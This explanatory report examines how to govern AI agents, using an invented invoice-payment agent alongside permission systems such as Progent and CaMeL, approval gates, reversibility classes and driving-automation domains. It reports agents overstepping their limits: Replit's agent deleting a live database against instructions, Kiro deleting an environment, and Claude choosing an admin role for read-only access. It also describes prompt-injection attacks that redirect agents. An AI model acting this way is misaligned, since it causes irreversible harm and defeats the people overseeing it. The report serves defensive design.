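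Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks of this kind, which steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. An accounts department faces the same problem with a false invoice for £430 that matches a real order. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's output may lead the update mechanism to relax those policies. The solver catches such a change, but the approver must still refuse it.

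CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues also introduced in 2025, deals with some of these attacks by tracking where information came from. It derives the steps of the task from the user's request alone, so text the agent reads later cannot add a step. It also labels each piece of data with its origin and checks those labels whenever the agent calls a tool (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). For the invoice agent, a rule could require the account number in a payment to come from the supplier file. The payment system would refuse a number copied from an invoice, even if the amount and the supplier's name were correct.

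In AgentDojo tests, CaMeL was much more secure than simpler defences such as removing unneeded tools or marking outside text as untrusted, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the resulting drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL makes the agent less useful and requires developers to rebuild it, whereas Progent fits between an existing agent and its tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also finds that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of the programming language Python, some features of which make it hard to prove where information can flow. A language designed for security would allow stronger guarantees.

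### Low-risk tasks first

Agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the May 2026 guidance. In its summary, CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, says organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The full guidance states that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. It also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive process instead of automating it.

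This advice would probably allow the invoice agent to match invoices to orders but not to change bank details. Releasing payments is a harder case because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners do not say how large a possible loss makes a task high-risk. A £500 limit might be enough for the advice to allow small payments.

The guidance also advises organisations to increase an agent's access and independence in phases, evaluate it continuously, and withdraw access after failures. Organisations can combine this approach with limits on harm by using the limits to cap what the agent may do in each phase and its record to decide when the next phase begins. The agencies support their advice with invented scenarios and report no trials, so it is best read as the judgment of experienced security staff. They want organisations to put reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency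 until standards and evaluation methods mature.

### Two failures with broad access

Rabanser and colleagues cite a July 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live production database against its instructions. The agent's permissions allowed it to delete the data, although it had no authority to do so.

The agent clearly lacked competence, because an agent that reliably followed instructions would have left the database alone. But it also had too much access. If it had worked on a copy, or through a login that could not delete live data, the same mistake would have done little harm. A spending limit written into a prompt could fail in the same way the instruction did.

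The second case is disputed. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, the previous December. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro make changes on its own, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. The newspaper's sources said that AWS treated such tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

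Amazon rejected this account. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said that it affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second incident affecting AWS entirely false. However, TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted anything.

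Amazon's explanation supports limiting permissions because it blames access, but it does not rule out the agent's decision as another cause. If the newspaper's sources are right, the interruption resulted from both a poor decision by the agent and a role that allowed the agent to carry it out. A better agent might have chosen a safer repair, but a narrower role would have blocked the deletion whatever the agent chose. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems, which adds a person's approval but does not by itself narrow the role.

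Giving each agent its own identity would remove the need to lend it an engineer's permissions. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS has since previewed such identities, along with dollar limits on what customers spend on AI models.

### Why people undo narrow permissions

Narrow permissions take work to write and maintain, and people often remove the ones that get in their way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user before it runs a command. Users who tire of the questions can write an allow-rule, which lets it run a class of commands without asking. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by hand for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had narrower-looking rules that allowed,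 for example, anything run through Python. Anthropic considers these practically equivalent to allowing any command, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions also began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic published these figures to promote auto mode, in which an automated reviewer replaces most of the questions. The figures do not show how many users ran the agent in an isolated environment, where a broad rule can do little harm. Still, Saltzer and Schroeder would have expected this pattern. They wanted protection to be easy enough to use that people would routinely apply it correctly, and repeated interruptions do not meet that standard.

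One reply is that the wrong people control these rules. A programmer can usually loosen the rules on their own computer with a few keystrokes. An accounts clerk should not be able to raise the limit in the payment system, and neither should the agent. The six agencies' guidance prohibits agents from changing their own privileges. This makes the limits harder to undo, but someone must be available to handle justified exceptions, or suppliers will be paid late.

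Software can also write more of the permission policies. Progent drafts its own and rarely needs to ask for approval. But models do not always choose narrow permissions. An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated reviewer caught the mismatch. A company that lets a model draft permissions therefore needs fixed limits that the draft cannot exceed. Progent sets such limits through general policies that override the ones written for each task.

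The work may also be smaller than it appears, because many agents mostly read. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates faults for the team running Kiro's own service. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can put controls on the rest. An accounts department could let its agent read invoices and orders freely and concentrate its controls on the few actions that move money. But reading is safe only if the agent cannot pass on what it reads. An agent that can open the supplier file and also send email to anyone could leak every supplier's bank details without changing a record.

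Broad permissions do less harm if they expire. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the company never reviewed the access it had granted at the start. If every exception ended after a week, staff would have to ask again for the ones they still needed, and the company would learn which limits were too tight. If a clerk needs the £500 limit lifted every Friday for the same courier's bill, the company should raise the limit for that supplier.

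## The view that people should approve irreversible actions

Some payments cannot be limited to a harmless amount. A company that owes a builder £80,000, for example, has to pay it in full. Supporters of human approval would let the agent prepare this payment but hold it at a confirmation gate, a point where an action waits until a person approves it.

Requiring a person's approval can be worthwhile even when the company doesn't know how competent the agent is. The company makes too few changes of bank details, and loses too much money from each mistake, for a clean record to justify dropping the check. An agent that gets one change in 500 wrong has a 37% chance of making a year's 500 changes without a mistake, but without checks, its mistakes would lose the company an average of £200,000 a year.

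People can also catch rare errors that no test has revealed. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from 1980, when computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. But those people had a second source of information, unlike a clerk who sees only the agent's summary of a payment.

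Approval also makes it clearer who is responsible. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, January 2026; version 1.5, May 2026), the organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee it remain accountable for what it does. If an agent makes a wrong payment, the vendor, the developer who set up the agent and the manager who chose its limits may all have contributed, but a recorded approval shows who agreed to the payment itself. It is fair to hold that person responsible only if they had enough time and information to refuse.

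### What makes an action irreversible

A company can restore a deleted invoice from a backup, but if it deletes a message it has sent, the recipient may already have read it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for truly restoring an earlier state. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever is acting must be able to restore it without another person's help, and the change must not have been seen, received or acted on by anyone outside. A log of old account numbers meets only the first condition.

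Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes:

- **No effect:** the action changes nothing outside the agent, so the agent may act alone.
- **Restorable:** the action meets the three conditions, so the agent may act and then notify someone.
- **Compensable:** a further action can produce an acceptable result at a known, limited cost. The agent should ask first or stay within a budget that someone has approved.
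- **Hard to recover:** recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. The agent should ask every time.
- **Irreversible:** nothing can recall the effects or make up for them, as when the agent discloses a secret. The agent should never act alone.

Compensation repairs some of the harm without undoing the action. If the company recovers a wrong payment after three weeks, the right supplier has still gone unpaid during that time and may have stopped deliveries.

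Researchers disagree about which actions can be compensated for. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or compensating would be too burdensome. *Task-State Governance* (2026) classes completed financial settlements as irreversible but a mistaken notification as compensable, because the agent can send a cancellation. Waghmare and Sufi class any content the agent deliberately sends to outsiders as irreversible. A cancellation may repair nearly all the harm from a wrong delivery date but none of the harm from a leaked list of bank details, so a message's content matters more than the act of sending it.

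*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing the consequences of an undo as well as the command for it. Changing a supplier's account number back takes seconds, but it does not return money already sent to the wrong account.

An undo can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi edited small test files, added a later change by someone else, and then tried to reverse the first edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the later change every time. A merge that removed only the first edit worked when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, but left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. In the accounts department, restoring last night's supplier file to correct one account number would erase every correct change clerks had made since.

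### Sorting the invoice agent's actions

Waghmare and Sufi do not intend their classes to replace an assessment of how serious the harm could be, so the company in this example has to consider both.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Harm if it is wrong | Gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Nothing to undo | None, if the agent cannot pass it on | No |
| Match an invoice or draft a payment | Yes | A few minutes' work | No |
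| Ask a supplier for a missing order number | No | Slight confusion | No |
| Send a company file to an outsider | No | Could expose every supplier's bank details | Yes |
| Release a payment of up to £500 | Only if the recipient returns it | Up to £500 | No, within the daily limit |
| Release a larger payment | Only if the recipient returns it | The whole payment | Yes |
| Change bank details | The record, but not later payments | £200,000 | Yes |
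| Permanently delete an invoice | No | A missing record in a dispute | Yes, or remove the permission |

IMDA recommends checkpoints for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and counts payments and outgoing communications as irreversible. If the company applied this to every message, a clerk would have to approve routine questions about order numbers. But IMDA also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, which is closer to the table.

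Its other two kinds of checkpoint are for unusual behaviour and for limits that users set. For example, a £300 payment to a supplier that normally charges £30 could go to a clerk for approval even though it is below the £500 limit.

The company can do without the gate on bank details if it limits payments to a new account until the supplier confirms it.

Dayos, a business software company in one of the framework's case studies, sorts work in a similar way. It scored each type of request to its IT department by the severity of a mistake, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the lowest-risk 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer must approve it. Dayos keeps the agent away from the remaining 10%, which include security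 changes. The case study gives no error rates.

Dayos counts requests for access among the fully reversible 60%. Dayos can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but the person will still know what they read in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access in the hard-to-recover class.

### Designing the gate

A clerk can approve each action or a whole plan. Approving 80 payments one at a time shows the clerk every amount and account number, but takes 80 decisions. Approving "pay today's matched invoices" takes one decision, but the clerk may not know where the money will go. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a dry run, in which the agent simulates a plan and shows the expected changes before making any. The clerk could then remove two doubtful payments from the list and approve the other 78. The payment system should release exactly those 78, and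 require new approval if an amount or account number changes.

Terminal 3, another company in IMDA's case studies, has a person approve limits before each monthly payroll. The human resources director signs a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits, although the agent could still pay a wrong salary within them.

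The company must also decide how long an approval lasts. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, needs new approval each session to edit files, but a user can permanently approve a shell command for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but also does something suspicious, such as writing an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can require approval again.

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear. To judge a change of bank details, the clerk needs the old and new account numbers, the supplier's message, and a phone number the company already had on file. The payment system should take these from its own records, because if the agent writes the request, the hidden instruction that caused a wrong change could also make it write a reassuring explanation. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

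The approver needs enough expertise to judge the action and enough authority to take it. IMDA says that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. By the same reasoning, a clerk who may sign payments up to £5,000 should not be able to approve the £80,000 payment to the builder. The company could require two people to approve its largest payments. If each independently catches half of the errors, together they catch three-quarters. But if both rely on the same misleading summary, the second person may catch almost no errors that the first missed.

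An irreversible action should not go ahead if nobody answers the request for approval. IMDA recommends refusing by default when the agent cannot reach a supervisor. This is the opposite of level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless someone vetoes the action in time. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a postponed action that times out can trigger a rollback, which also compensates for steps the agent has already taken. Waiting has costs too, such as late fees, so the company should name a deputy for when the usual approver is away.

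### Recognising a consequential action

An approval requirement works only if the system detects which actions need approval. An agent that misunderstands an action may also misjudge whether to ask for approval. IMDA therefore advises companies to enforce approval in the system around the agent where possible, rather than through the prompt.

Waghmare and Sufi's program looks up the tool and the values the agent passes to it, without using a language model. It treats any unrecognised call as irreversible. They also tested a simpler source of information, the labels developers can use to mark a tool as read-only or destructive under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. For 61 of 481 tools, the labels and the researchers' own ratings led to different decisions about whether the agent should ask for approval.

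Their own ratings are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original ones, and 67 were in a higher class. Rating actions is difficult partly because the same action can have different results on different systems. When they closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box and then reopened it, Chromium and Firefox recovered the text but Safari did not. A company should therefore test an undo on its own systems before letting an agent rely on it.

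Earlier steps can also make an action dangerous. For example, sending a message is riskier after the agent has read confidential data. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often different rules would have asked for approval. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks.

| When the agent must ask | Harmful actions that would have waited, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
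|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before any action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| By reversibility class, with extra checks on outgoing calls after reading data | 29 | 1,904 |

Asking only about severe actions avoided many requests but missed most of the attacks. The third rule caught 11 more attacks than the second with only nine extra requests, but it caught all 11 only because it treated visiting a web page as a possible leak. The third rule would also have interrupted about 85% of the ordinary runs that had succeeded. These counts don't measure whether people would have refused the harmful actions.

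### Accountability and European law

IMDA wants organisations to assign responsibility before they deploy an agent. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams test and monitor them, security teams protect them, and users follow the rules. At PwC Singapore, staff must check any report that an agent drafts, but the team that built the agent manages changes to the model. This division makes sense because an accounts clerk cannot be expected to know when a vendor's update has changed how the agent reads invoices.

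IMDA also recommends tracking how often approvers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate is as ambiguous as Weber and Taneja's correction rate, so the company would need to plant known errors here too.

The European Union will legally require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. National Law Review says this category covers fields including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants could fall within it, but one that pays suppliers probably would not.

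*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

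Article 14 requires human oversight proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, not approval of every action. But the power to reverse an output does not help once an irreversible action has taken effect, so human approval beforehand is the more natural way to meet the requirement for such actions.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

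### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, make a stronger claim. They argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

Mitchell and colleagues define five levels by how much of a program the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model acts as a router, choosing between paths that a developer has written. At the third, it chooses a tool and the values to pass to it, and at the fourth it also decides which step to take next and when to stop. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code. In their main statement of the position, they add that this code goes "beyond predefined constraints".

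They reviewed research, product descriptions and news reports to see how handing over control affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. An inaccurate model may pick the wrong tool, but in a multi-step agent one mistake can lead to another. Steps that seem safe on their own can also combine to cause harm. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can block contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create a security hole that its developers did not foresee.

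Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient, but they see no clear benefit in full autonomy. They prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. Their analysis gives good reasons to expect risk to rise with autonomy, but it does not measure how much accidents increase at each level of autonomy.

The line around full autonomy is hard to draw. Under their table, an invoice agent that writes and runs ten lines of code to add up a spreadsheet is fully autonomous. An agent that releases million-pound payments through a ready-made tool is a level lower, although it could do far more harm. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, draw the line at systems that can develop their own objectives and lack responsible human oversight, which would exclude the spreadsheet agent. *AI Agents and Hard Choices*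 (2025) comments that a ban on agents setting or changing their own objectives might also require a very fine distinction.

Lassiter and Bent report that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Coding agents already write and run code routinely, so this cannot be right if doing so is enough to make an agent fully autonomous.

A company that wants people to approve irreversible actions does best to focus on the agent's constraints. A developer can require approval for payments made through a known tool, but an agent that can write any program might reach the bank by another route. If its code runs in a closed environment without a network connection or bank login, that code can do little harm. The company can therefore test whether the agent can get around its limits, which is easier than testing whether it is "fully autonomous".

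Another objection is that people can make the work worse. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that mood, hunger and lack of sleep make people inconsistent, and that some supporters of full autonomy hope AI could offset human error. A clerk who redoes the work of a more accurate agent may introduce mistakes. Waiting for approval can also do harm. If an agent detects at three in the morning that someone has stolen a login, it should not wait until nine to freeze payments.

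But a clerk can approve a payment without redoing the work. A clerk who can only release or hold a payment cannot mistype the account number, though wrongful refusals and delays can still do harm. The company can also let the agent freeze payments on its own, because a clerk can lift the freeze in the morning, but still require approval to send the money. For urgent actions that nobody can reverse, people can decide in advance when the agent may act and keep the means to stop it. They then no longer approve each action, but they keep the human control that Mitchell and colleagues want to preserve.

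## The view that competence should be certified for a defined domain

To decide in advance when an agent may act alone, people need some description of the situations it can handle. Supporters of certification would write that description down, test the agent in those situations, and assume no competence outside them. An agent certified for typed invoices in pounds would have to stop when it received an invoice in euros.

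The main reason to certify an agent for a defined domain is that its error rate varies with the kind of task. Suppose a company's agent makes 25,000 small payments a year. Of these, 20,000 are for typed invoices from familiar suppliers, and the agent gets one in 5,000 wrong. The other 5,000 involve new suppliers, handwriting or foreign currencies, and it gets one in 50 wrong. In total, 104 payments a year are wrong, or about one in 240. If a wrong payment loses £200 on average and a clerk catches half the errors, a £1 check saves an average of only 42p. A company that looked only at the overall error rate would therefore stop checking small payments. But a check on one of the unusual invoices saves an average of £2. By checking only those, the company spends £5,000 and avoids losses of £10,000.

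An agent may have permission to do tasks outside the domain it was tested on. For example, a £400 payment to a new supplier in Poland is within the agent's £500 limit, but nobody has tested the agent on such payments. A stated domain also gives testers something definite to sample from. If the domain is typed invoices in pounds, they can collect 2,000 of them and count the agent's mistakes, but "accounts work" is too vague to test this way.

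### The levels of driving automation

Car makers and regulators already use this idea. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually known as J3016, sorts driving features into six levels according to who drives and who handles the fallback. Driving includes steering, controlling speed and watching the road. The fallback means taking over or bringing the car to a safe stop when the system fails or conditions become unsuitable.

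| Level | Name | Who drives while the feature is on | Who handles the fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | The person | The person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The person, with help on steering or speed | The person | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Partial automation | The system steers and controls speed while the person watches the road | The person | Limited conditions |
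| 3 | Conditional automation | The system | The person, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | High automation | The system | The system | Limited conditions |
| 5 | Full automation | The system | The system | Wherever a human driver could manage |

At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. Under an earlier edition of the standard (SAE International, 2016), the system is expected to keep driving for at least several seconds after it signals the person to do so. At Level 4 the system has to reach a minimal risk condition without help. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car parked on the hard shoulder would normally qualify.

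The "limited conditions" in the table are the feature's operational design domain, which can include road types, speeds, weather and time of day. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a Level 3 feature that drives in slow, dense traffic on divided highways. When the traffic clears or a snowstorm begins, the feature alerts the driver to take over.

A level means very little without its domain. A shuttle that circles a business park at 15 miles an hour in dry weather can be Level 4, and so can a taxi that crosses a city at night in the rain. SAE International explains that the level reflects the role the designers intended for the system, not necessarily how well the system performs it. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the levels describe features, not whole vehicles, so one car can have features at different levels.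 Feng and colleagues' levels likewise don't show which invoices an agent can handle.

### Staged permits in California

Under rules that California adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and finally deploys them to the public. In *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin reports that most manufacturers must complete 50,000 autonomous miles with a driver before testing without one, and another 50,000 without a driver before deployment. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. No other state sets such figures. The miles are better evidence that a car has encountered the conditions in its domain than that its fatality rate is low. Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's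 New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The California Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for deploying autonomous vehicles. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to state in its application the domain in which its cars will drive themselves, and to certify that they cannot do so outside it. The manufacturer must list the conditions the system cannot handle reliably, such as fog, black ice or roadworks, and explain how the car will react to them. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

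Even if its cars have a good record in the approved domain, the manufacturer has to apply again and get approval before they can drive in a new area, on a new type of road, at different hours, or more than 15 miles an hour faster than the permit allows. For most vehicles, it must also complete 25,000 test miles throughout the new domain.

The rules do not list a new version of the driving software among the changes that require a new application, and they leave manufacturers to validate their own updates. The permit also has no expiry date, and lasts until the manufacturer surrenders it or the DMV suspends or revokes it. Copying these two features for an AI agent would be risky, because a new model can change how the agent reads every invoice.

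The DMV can also shrink a domain by reducing the area, the hours or the number of cars, or by requiring a test driver again. In an emergency, local officials can close an area to driverless cars, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

### The suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, with immediate effect. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which Cruise disputed. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the suspension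 in effect returned it to the first stage.

The car had misjudged the collision, so its fallback of moving to a safer place made the injury worse. A system therefore needs to recognise what has gone wrong before it can choose a safe response. The DMV also relied on Cruise for information about the accident. Misrepresenting safety information and posing an imminent hazard both remain grounds for immediate suspension under the 2026 rules. An imminent hazard means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before the DMV can finish investigating.

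The suspension covered the whole fleet because every car ran similar software and might have made the same mistake. If an invoice agent pays a forged invoice, the company should likewise suspend every copy of the agent. It can do this only if it still has clerks who know how to pay invoices.

### The UK's careful and competent driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes the domain part of the legal test for self-driving. A vehicle passes if one of its features can drive it safely and legally while nobody controls it or watches the road in order to intervene. The transport secretary must judge this by the location and circumstances of the intended journeys, so the same car may pass on a motorway and fail in a town centre. The authorisation must specify those locations and circumstances.

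For authorised cars that can ask a person to take over, the Act calls for rules that give the person enough time to respond, keep the car driving safely in the meantime, and ensure it can cope if the person never responds. This addresses a weakness of Level 3, where the person may have fallen asleep by the time the car asks.

A single traffic offence by an authorised vehicle gives the transport secretary grounds to change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The secretary can also suspend it temporarily on suspicion alone while an enquiry takes place. Under Weber and Taneja's rule, by contrast, an agent can make several mistakes before its correction rate crosses the demotion threshold. That is reasonable for £200 payments, but a company should act after the first wrong change of bank details.

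The Act also requires a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In *Automated Vehicles*, a June 2026 consultation by the Department for Transport, the government argues that this is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It proposes ten principles based on behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and operating only within design limits. It rejects a numerical target for now because early deployments in Britain will be too small to show whether cars meet one. It cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States, but warns that other operators' results may differ.

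An accounts department could likewise compare its agent with a careful and competent clerk, who phones a supplier before changing its bank details, even on a busy day, and asks for help when an invoice makes no sense. But the UK standard is still untried. The sections of the Act that set up authorisation had not come into force by mid-June 2026, and the transport secretary cannot authorise a vehicle until Parliament has approved the safety principles.

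### A sample domain for the invoice agent

Lawyers have begun to apply this legislation to software. *Levels of Autonomy*, a paper on liability law, uses the UK Act as a case study for deciding who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm. A company can also borrow the idea of a defined domain, as in the following invented example about releasing small payments without a clerk.

| Condition | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
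|---|---|---|
| Supplier | On file for a year, with ten paid invoices | New, or with bank details changed in the last 90 days |
| Currency | Pounds | Any other currency |
| Amount | Up to £500, and at most twice the supplier's usual invoice | Anything larger |
| Language | English | Any other language, or a mixture |
| Source of document | Typed PDF from the supplier's account on the company's portal | Email attachment, photograph or handwriting |
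| Order | Matches an open order that warehouse staff have marked as delivered | No order, or a partial delivery |
| Systems touched | Reads invoices, orders and the supplier file; writes drafts and payment status | Any other system |
| Software | The model, prompt and tools that the company tested | Any change to them |

The test for having left the domain is that at least one condition fails. If C₁ to C₈ are the sets of payments that meet each condition, the agent may release a payment x alone only when

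x ∈ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ C₈.

A program outside the agent should make these checks before each payment. If it cannot complete a check, for instance because it does not recognise the language, it should treat the invoice as outside the domain. Most of the checks are easy to make against the company's records. Detecting handwriting is harder, and the company would need to measure how often the program gets it wrong.

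Each condition also sends more work to the clerks. If each of the eight conditions held for 97% of invoices, independently of the others, only 78% of invoices would meet them all. The company should therefore drop any condition that doesn't affect the agent's error rate.

When an invoice fails a check, the payment system blocks the payment. The agent leaves it as a draft, and a clerk receives it with a note saying which condition failed. The agent can continue with other invoices. But if ten invoices fail within an hour, or someone has changed the model, the agent stops releasing payments and its payment login expires. Like a Level 4 fallback, this works when nobody is in the office.

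To add euro payments to the agent's domain, the company could let the agent draft them for a clerk to approve, and keep a separate record of its mistakes. California's requirement for test miles throughout the new domain is useful here too, because a test of 1,000 invoices that includes only five in euros provides almost no evidence of how well the agent handles euro invoices. The company can also narrow the domain at short notice. If a supplier reports that someone has broken into its email, a manager can remove that supplier from the domain and let clerks handle its invoices.

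### A mathematical version

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues express similar ideas mathematically in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026). An assume-guarantee contract states that a component guarantees some property with a given probability if some assumption holds. They propose three layers of checks, in which each layer's guarantee supplies the assumption for the next.

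The user layer checks a plan against the user's intentions and the rules before the agent observes its surroundings. The operational layer then checks whether current conditions are within the domain, and the functional layer monitors the action as it happens. In the paper's example, a robot in a care setting has to visit three rooms. The operational layer blocks one visit because a clinical procedure is under way and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. The functional layer makes the robot wait when a resident enters the corridor.

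The domain is a set W_ODD of approved states of the world, within the set W of all the states the agent could reach. From its sensors or records, the operational layer forms an estimate, ŵ, of the current state and decides whether it is in W_ODD. The answer must be yes or no. If it is yes, the layer also sets an "autonomy envelope",

E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H),

where L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of actions and tools the agent may use, and H is how long it may run before the next checkpoint. For a familiar supplier, the envelope might let the invoice agent release 50 payments before a clerk looks at the results. For a supplier that changed its address last week, it might allow only drafts. This makes autonomy depend on the case in hand, whereas a promotion rule gives the agent one level for a whole skill.

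Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees. Then, provided the right-hand side is positive,

Pr(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2.

The bound holds whether or not the layers' failures are related. If each layer fails once in 1,000 uses, the whole system fails at most three times in 1,000. That is a weaker assurance than it may seem, because the invoice agent's original error rate was only two in 1,000. To guarantee no more than one failure in 5,000, each layer could fail about once in 15,000 uses. Bensalem and colleagues also give an exact formula,

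Pr(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU,

where p_O|U is the probability that the operational layer succeeds when the user layer has, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional layer succeeds when both others have. Someone still has to measure these probabilities.

Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the bounds with estimated figures and do not report a trial of the architecture. They point out that each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones, so standard methods for independent samples cannot directly supply the probabilities. Several layers may also rely on the same language model and fail together. They cite a benchmark in which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, but accept that this result is consistent with their argument and does not prove it.

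Bensalem and colleagues' claim that an agent needs at least three layers is also less demanding than it sounds. They argue that the information for each check arrives at a different time. The company knows its payment rules in advance, learns whether a supplier's bank details have changed when it looks them up, and can confirm the final account number only as the payment goes out. One program could make all three checks in turn, though Bensalem and colleagues would say that it had recreated the three layers internally. Their claim is therefore useful as guidance on when to check, and it doesn't require the company to buy three separate products.

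### Where agents differ from cars

A car can detect rain with a sensor, but an unusual request to an agent may look ordinary. For example, "Please settle the balance as agreed" might refer to a repayment plan unlike anything in the agent's tests. Bensalem and colleagues note that similar wording can have very different meanings, and that researchers lack a good way to measure the distance between meanings. Existing detectors look for inputs that differ from a model's training data, which does not establish whether the agent is inside its certified domain.

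Missing such cases can greatly increase the agent's error rate. In the earlier example, 20,000 payments were ordinary and 5,000 were unusual. If the domain check lets a fifth of the unusual ones through, the agent releases 21,000 payments alone and gets about 24 wrong, 20 of them among the 1,000 unusual invoices. Its error rate on these payments is then about one in 875, although its certified rate is one in 5,000. The company therefore has to test the domain check as well as the agent, and can use seeded invoices for this as it would with a clerk.

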